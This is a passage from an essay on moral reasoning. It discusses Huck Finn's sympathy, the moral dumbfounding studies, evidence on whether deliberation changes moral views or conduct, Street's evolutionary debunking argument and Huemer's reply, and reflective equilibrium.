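Philosophers also dispute whether Huck's sympathy was as unreasonable as he believed. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn*, a reply from 1975, takes Bennett to imply that following sympathy over morality is irrational. But Jim's friendship and his longing for freedom are good reasons to help him, and Huck responds to them even though he doesn't think of them as reasons. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects the claim that Huck deserves no praise because he didn't believe he should help Jim.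 If that is right, a person can be sensitive to a reason that his deliberation leaves out.

### Arguments that come after the verdict

Calhoun's arguments fit Haidt's view that we usually reason about morality the way a lawyer defends a client. On his social intuitionist model, we have an intuition about a situation, reach a verdict, and only then look for arguments, mostly to persuade other people. An argument can change a listener's mind, but mainly by prompting a new intuition. We also adopt our friends' verdicts without hearing any argument. Haidt allows that people can reason their way to a verdict against their first intuition, or change their intuition by privately imagining themselves in someone else's position, but he thinks both are uncommon.

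The best-known evidence for the model comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which reports interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20% of the students said at first that this was all right. The interviewer then challenged every reason the others gave. If a student mentioned inbreeding, he pointed to the contraception, and if they mentioned emotional harm, he replied that there had been none. By the end 32% approved, but many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt and his colleagues call this state moral dumbfounding.

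Several critics reply that the students had good reasons, which the interviewer wrongly dismissed. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson thinks Julie and Mark behaved recklessly, whatever happened afterwards. Railton makes the same point with a brother and sister who play Russian roulette on holiday. The gun doesn't go off, they enjoy the game and they feel closer afterwards, but nobody thinks this makes playing it all right.

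The students may also not have believed the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate parts of it for believability from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that there would be no bad consequences averaged 20. In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved, and none of those who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe that nobody would suffer. When the interviewer asked about this inconsistency, most said they had felt under pressure, or thought they had to answer as if the act were harmless.

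Royzman and colleagues then looked for people who had no reason to disapprove of the act. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if nobody suffers. Four of the 14 still said the act was not all right. After interviewers pointed out the conflict in their answers, only one of the four still gave conflicting answers, and he could not or would not resolve the conflict.

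McHugh, McGann and colleagues object in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that pointing out a conflict also puts people under pressure. More importantly, someone may accept a reason without having based a judgment on it. They imagine Pat, who doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. When a friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat says "exactly", but the crowd wasn't why he refused. In their first study, 22 people said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, and 12 of them had accepted one of the reasons that were supposed to explain why people condemn the pair.

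In McHugh and colleagues' largest study, 88 of 502 people chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." The researchers then excluded only those who had both mentioned a relevant reason unprompted and accepted it. If the reason was about harm, people also had to apply it consistently, for example by condemning boxing and contact sports. That left 69 people, about 14% of the sample, who seemed to be dumbfounded. Requiring people to condemn these sports is too strict, because someone can think that incest endangers a family without objecting to contact sports. But 52 people still seemed to be dumbfounded without that requirement.

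McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found similar rates outside the West. About 17% of 42 Chinese students and 18% of 181 Indian participants gave the dumbfounded answer about Julie and Mark. In a third sample, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, 16% gave it about a family who eat their dead dog. Taboos weren't the only cause, since 26% of the Indian participants gave it about pushing a man in front of a trolley. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* tested 1,686 people and found that a distracting mental task made participants less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but didn't change their verdicts. This suggests that people can keep a judgment without having their reasons at hand.

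So dumbfounding is real but much less common than the original interviews suggested, and most people who condemn Julie and Mark can give a reason. Being dumbfounded also isn't always unreasonable. Someone who can't find the mistake in a clever proof that 1 equals 2 should still believe that 1 doesn't equal 2. The 69 people may have been in a similar position, or they may have been defending a mere taboo, and we can't tell which from their answers.

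### Whether reasoning changes minds or conduct

A good argument might change some moral verdicts, even if people usually argue for verdicts they already hold. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested this in 2012 with the story of Julie and Mark. Some people read a strong argument in the siblings' defence, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent inbreeding and so is irrelevant when a couple use contraception. Others read a weak one, that the act added to the love in the world. People who had to wait two minutes before answering were more lenient if they had read the strong argument, but the quality of the argument made no difference to those who answered at once. The result is what a rationalist would hope for, though other researchers have struggled to reproduce a companion experiment in which solving trick puzzles made people more utilitarian.

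Getting people to deliberate has little effect on their moral judgments on average. Rahal (2025) reports that a meta-analysis with Alina Fahrenwaldt, Jerome Olsen and Susann Fiedler, covering 731 results from 139 studies, found only a small difference between intuitive and deliberate judgments of moral dilemmas. Deliberation also doesn't always favour the consequentialist answer. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

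Calming an emotion may do more. *Liberating Reason From the Passions* presents three studies of reappraisal, which means thinking about an upsetting situation in a way that makes it less upsetting, as a surgeon might look at a wound. In the first two, people who reappraised more made fewer intuitive judgments about disgusting cases, and the second also linked reappraisal with longer deliberation. In the third, people told to reappraise while watching an emotional film later reacted less strongly to moral dilemmas, and made fewer intuitive judgments, than people who just watched it. This suggests that feelings influence moral judgments, but not that calmer judgments are better, since people can also reappraise atrocities, as Himmler arguably did when he told his doctor that they had to "cleanse the soil".

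Professional philosophers should be the best case for deliberation, and Haidt treats them as an exception to his account. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas in different orders to more than 300 philosophers and a larger group of other people. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. For instance, people judge turning the trolley more harshly if they have just read about pushing the man. The order also affected whether philosophers later accepted the general principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. They had presumably known this principle for years, yet some seem to have adjusted their view of it to fit the answers they had just given.

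Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the effect again in 2015, and it was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce it either. The result has held up, but it concerns unusually difficult cases and doesn't show that reordering the questions would change philosophers' minds about slavery.

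Deliberation may also change what people believe without changing what they do. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that about 60% of ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not clearly different from the 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields who said the same.

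Controlled studies of teaching have had more encouraging results. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Students in both groups read an article and held a 50-minute discussion, and they could also watch a video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also had campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed the same in the charity group.

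A second study by the same researchers, with 730 students, found a similar result. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among students with receipts, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, while students who hadn't taken the class bought as much as before. Half of the students in the class had also watched a film with footage of factory farms. The film may have reduced their purchases a little further, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions, even though we might expect footage to move people more than an article.

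This is good evidence that a class built around an argument can change both opinions and conduct, but weaker evidence that the argument caused the change. The students may have gone along with what their classmates seemed to think, as Haidt would predict, or the article itself may have made them pity the animals. The receipts also do not show that the students came to a truer view, since a skilful teacher could presumably have persuaded some vegetarians to eat meat.

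### Contaminated tools

To know whether reflection improves our moral views or merely changes them, we need a way to tell which views are better. The philosopher Sharon Street thinks this is a serious problem for anyone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on us. When we reflect, we use some of our moral judgments to assess others. If evolution distorted all of them from the start, the judgments we use as standards are no better than the ones we are checking. In a passage that Huemer quotes, Street compares this to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools."

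Huemer replies that a set of mostly false judgments can still lead us to the truth. Suppose a detective separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two of them say that the getaway car's number plate was X78 41A, and the other four each give a different number. At least four of the six must be wrong, but the detective can still be fairly confident that the plate was X78 41A, because two people are unlikely to come up with the same wrong number by chance. Similarly, Huemer suggests that even if only a third of our moral intuitions are accurate, the accurate ones should fit together, while the mistaken ones should mostly conflict with them and with one another.

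Suppose each witness has a one in three chance of being right, and a mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of a million wrong plates. The chance that two witnesses are both right is one in nine, while the chance that both name the same wrong plate is less than one in two million. If they agree, they are therefore 250,000 times more likely to both be right than to both be wrong.

This calculation makes two assumptions that often fail in ethics. One is that there are many ways to be wrong. If the detective had asked only whether the car turned left or right, at least three of the six witnesses would have had to give the same answer, even if they were all guessing. Many moral questions also have only two possible answers, since an act is either permissible or wrong. Huemer can answer that a whole moral outlook contains many separate judgments, and that mistaken ones are unlikely to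 fit together as well as true ones.

The other assumption is that the witnesses made their mistakes independently. If two of them had heard the same bystander shout a number, they would agree whether or not it was right. Slave owners' beliefs about property, obedience and racial hierarchy likewise fitted together well because a single institution encouraged them all. Natural selection might have had a similar effect on everyone by leading us to love our children, return favours and resent cheats. These attitudes fit together whether or not they are correct.

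Huemer's second reply, which he considers more important, is that nonmoral facts can show that an intuition is unreliable, and that each kind of bias pushes our intuitions in a particular direction. His rules for screening intuitions assume this. The reply is reasonable, and it means that not all of our tools are contaminated in Street's sense. But it makes Huemer's witness example less helpful, because errors are most likely to agree when they all lean the same way. And like Hutton's method of filtering emotions, it helps us decide what to discard but doesn't show that what remains is true.

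Whether moral judgments resemble independent witnesses therefore depends on whose judgments they are and which bias we are worried about. Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in South Carolina, and Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland. Both campaigned to abolish slavery. Self-interest would have pushed them in opposite directions, so it can't explain why they agreed. But both were Christian, so their agreement doesn't answer someone who thinks Christianity misled them. It also doesn't answer someone who thinks evolution misled them, and we can't find a witness independent of human nature because everyone we could consult is human.

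Street concludes that what is valuable depends on our own attitudes, not that we should give up on ethics. On this view, there are no independent truths for evolution to have led us away from, and reflection can succeed by making our attitudes consistent. She accepts the implication that a perfectly consistent person who valued torture above everything else would have good reason to torture people. Anyone unwilling to accept this still needs an answer to her objection. Trusting emotions instead doesn't help, because evolution shaped those too.

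### Principles and reactions correcting each other

Many philosophers think we should neither derive everything from principles nor treat our reactions as final. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which Singer rejects, uses principles and reactions to correct each other. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we give up whichever is less plausible.

Suppose Anna and Ben try this on the case of J.'s neighbour. Anna's principle "no agreement, no debt" explains why you owe nothing to a stranger who washes your car without asking and then demands ten euros. Ben accepts that, but points out that the neighbour asked for help and then let J. do nearly all the work. Anna changes her principle to say that someone who asks for a large favour owes something in return, though not a fixed price. Ben then notices that the new principle doesn't require the neighbour to pay for a 150-euro diving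 course. He still thinks that the neighbour should have offered J. lunch, but he is less indignant about the diving.

Singer argues that the method is either conservative or empty. Rawls modelled it on science, where we test a theory against data. But we use scientific theories to explain the world, whereas a moral theory is an account of what we ought to do, and it could reject all our ordinary judgments and still be the best theory. If we must keep most of those judgments, we end up with a tidier version of what we already believed. Calhoun could have reached that kind of equilibrium. The version Singer finds nearly empty is the wider one defended by the philosopher Norman Daniels, in which we also consider rival moral theories and any grounds for distrusting our judgments, such as the evolutionary ones Singer offers.

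The first half of this objection is fair to the narrow version, but the second half seems too harsh on the wide version, which still requires people to give reasons for what they keep and to take account of facts they would prefer to ignore. Calhoun would have had to consider what he would think of slavery if he were a slave, and why nearly everyone who defended it as good for the slaves was free. He might have found answers that satisfied him, so the method doesn't guarantee a good result. But a method can be useful without guaranteeing one, as the scientific method is.

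Another problem is deciding which reactions to include at the start. Rawls wanted to leave out judgments people make when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. This would remove many errors, but it would also count against Huck's reluctance to betray Jim, which came when he felt sick, and in favour of his decision to report him, which made him feel easy and happy. Bennett would let Huck's distress count. He thinks we should test our principles against our sympathies but not give our sympathies a "blank cheque". He also thinks good principles protect us when we are too angry or depressed to feel much for anyone.

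Even then, people can restore agreement by changing either the principle or the feeling. In Bennett's example, the poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier. After what he saw there, including a man choking to death in a gas attack, he could no longer believe that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards kept his principle and adjusted the feeling. He taught that the saints in heaven will not pity the damned, because they will know that God doesn't. Bennett is sure that many of Himmler's men also lost their pity, which would have freed them from conflict too. Principle and feeling agree in all these cases, so to tell them apart we can ask what produced the agreement. Owen changed his mind after learning what such a death was like, whereas an executioner who no longer feels anything by his thousandth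 victim has learned nothing new about the people he kills.
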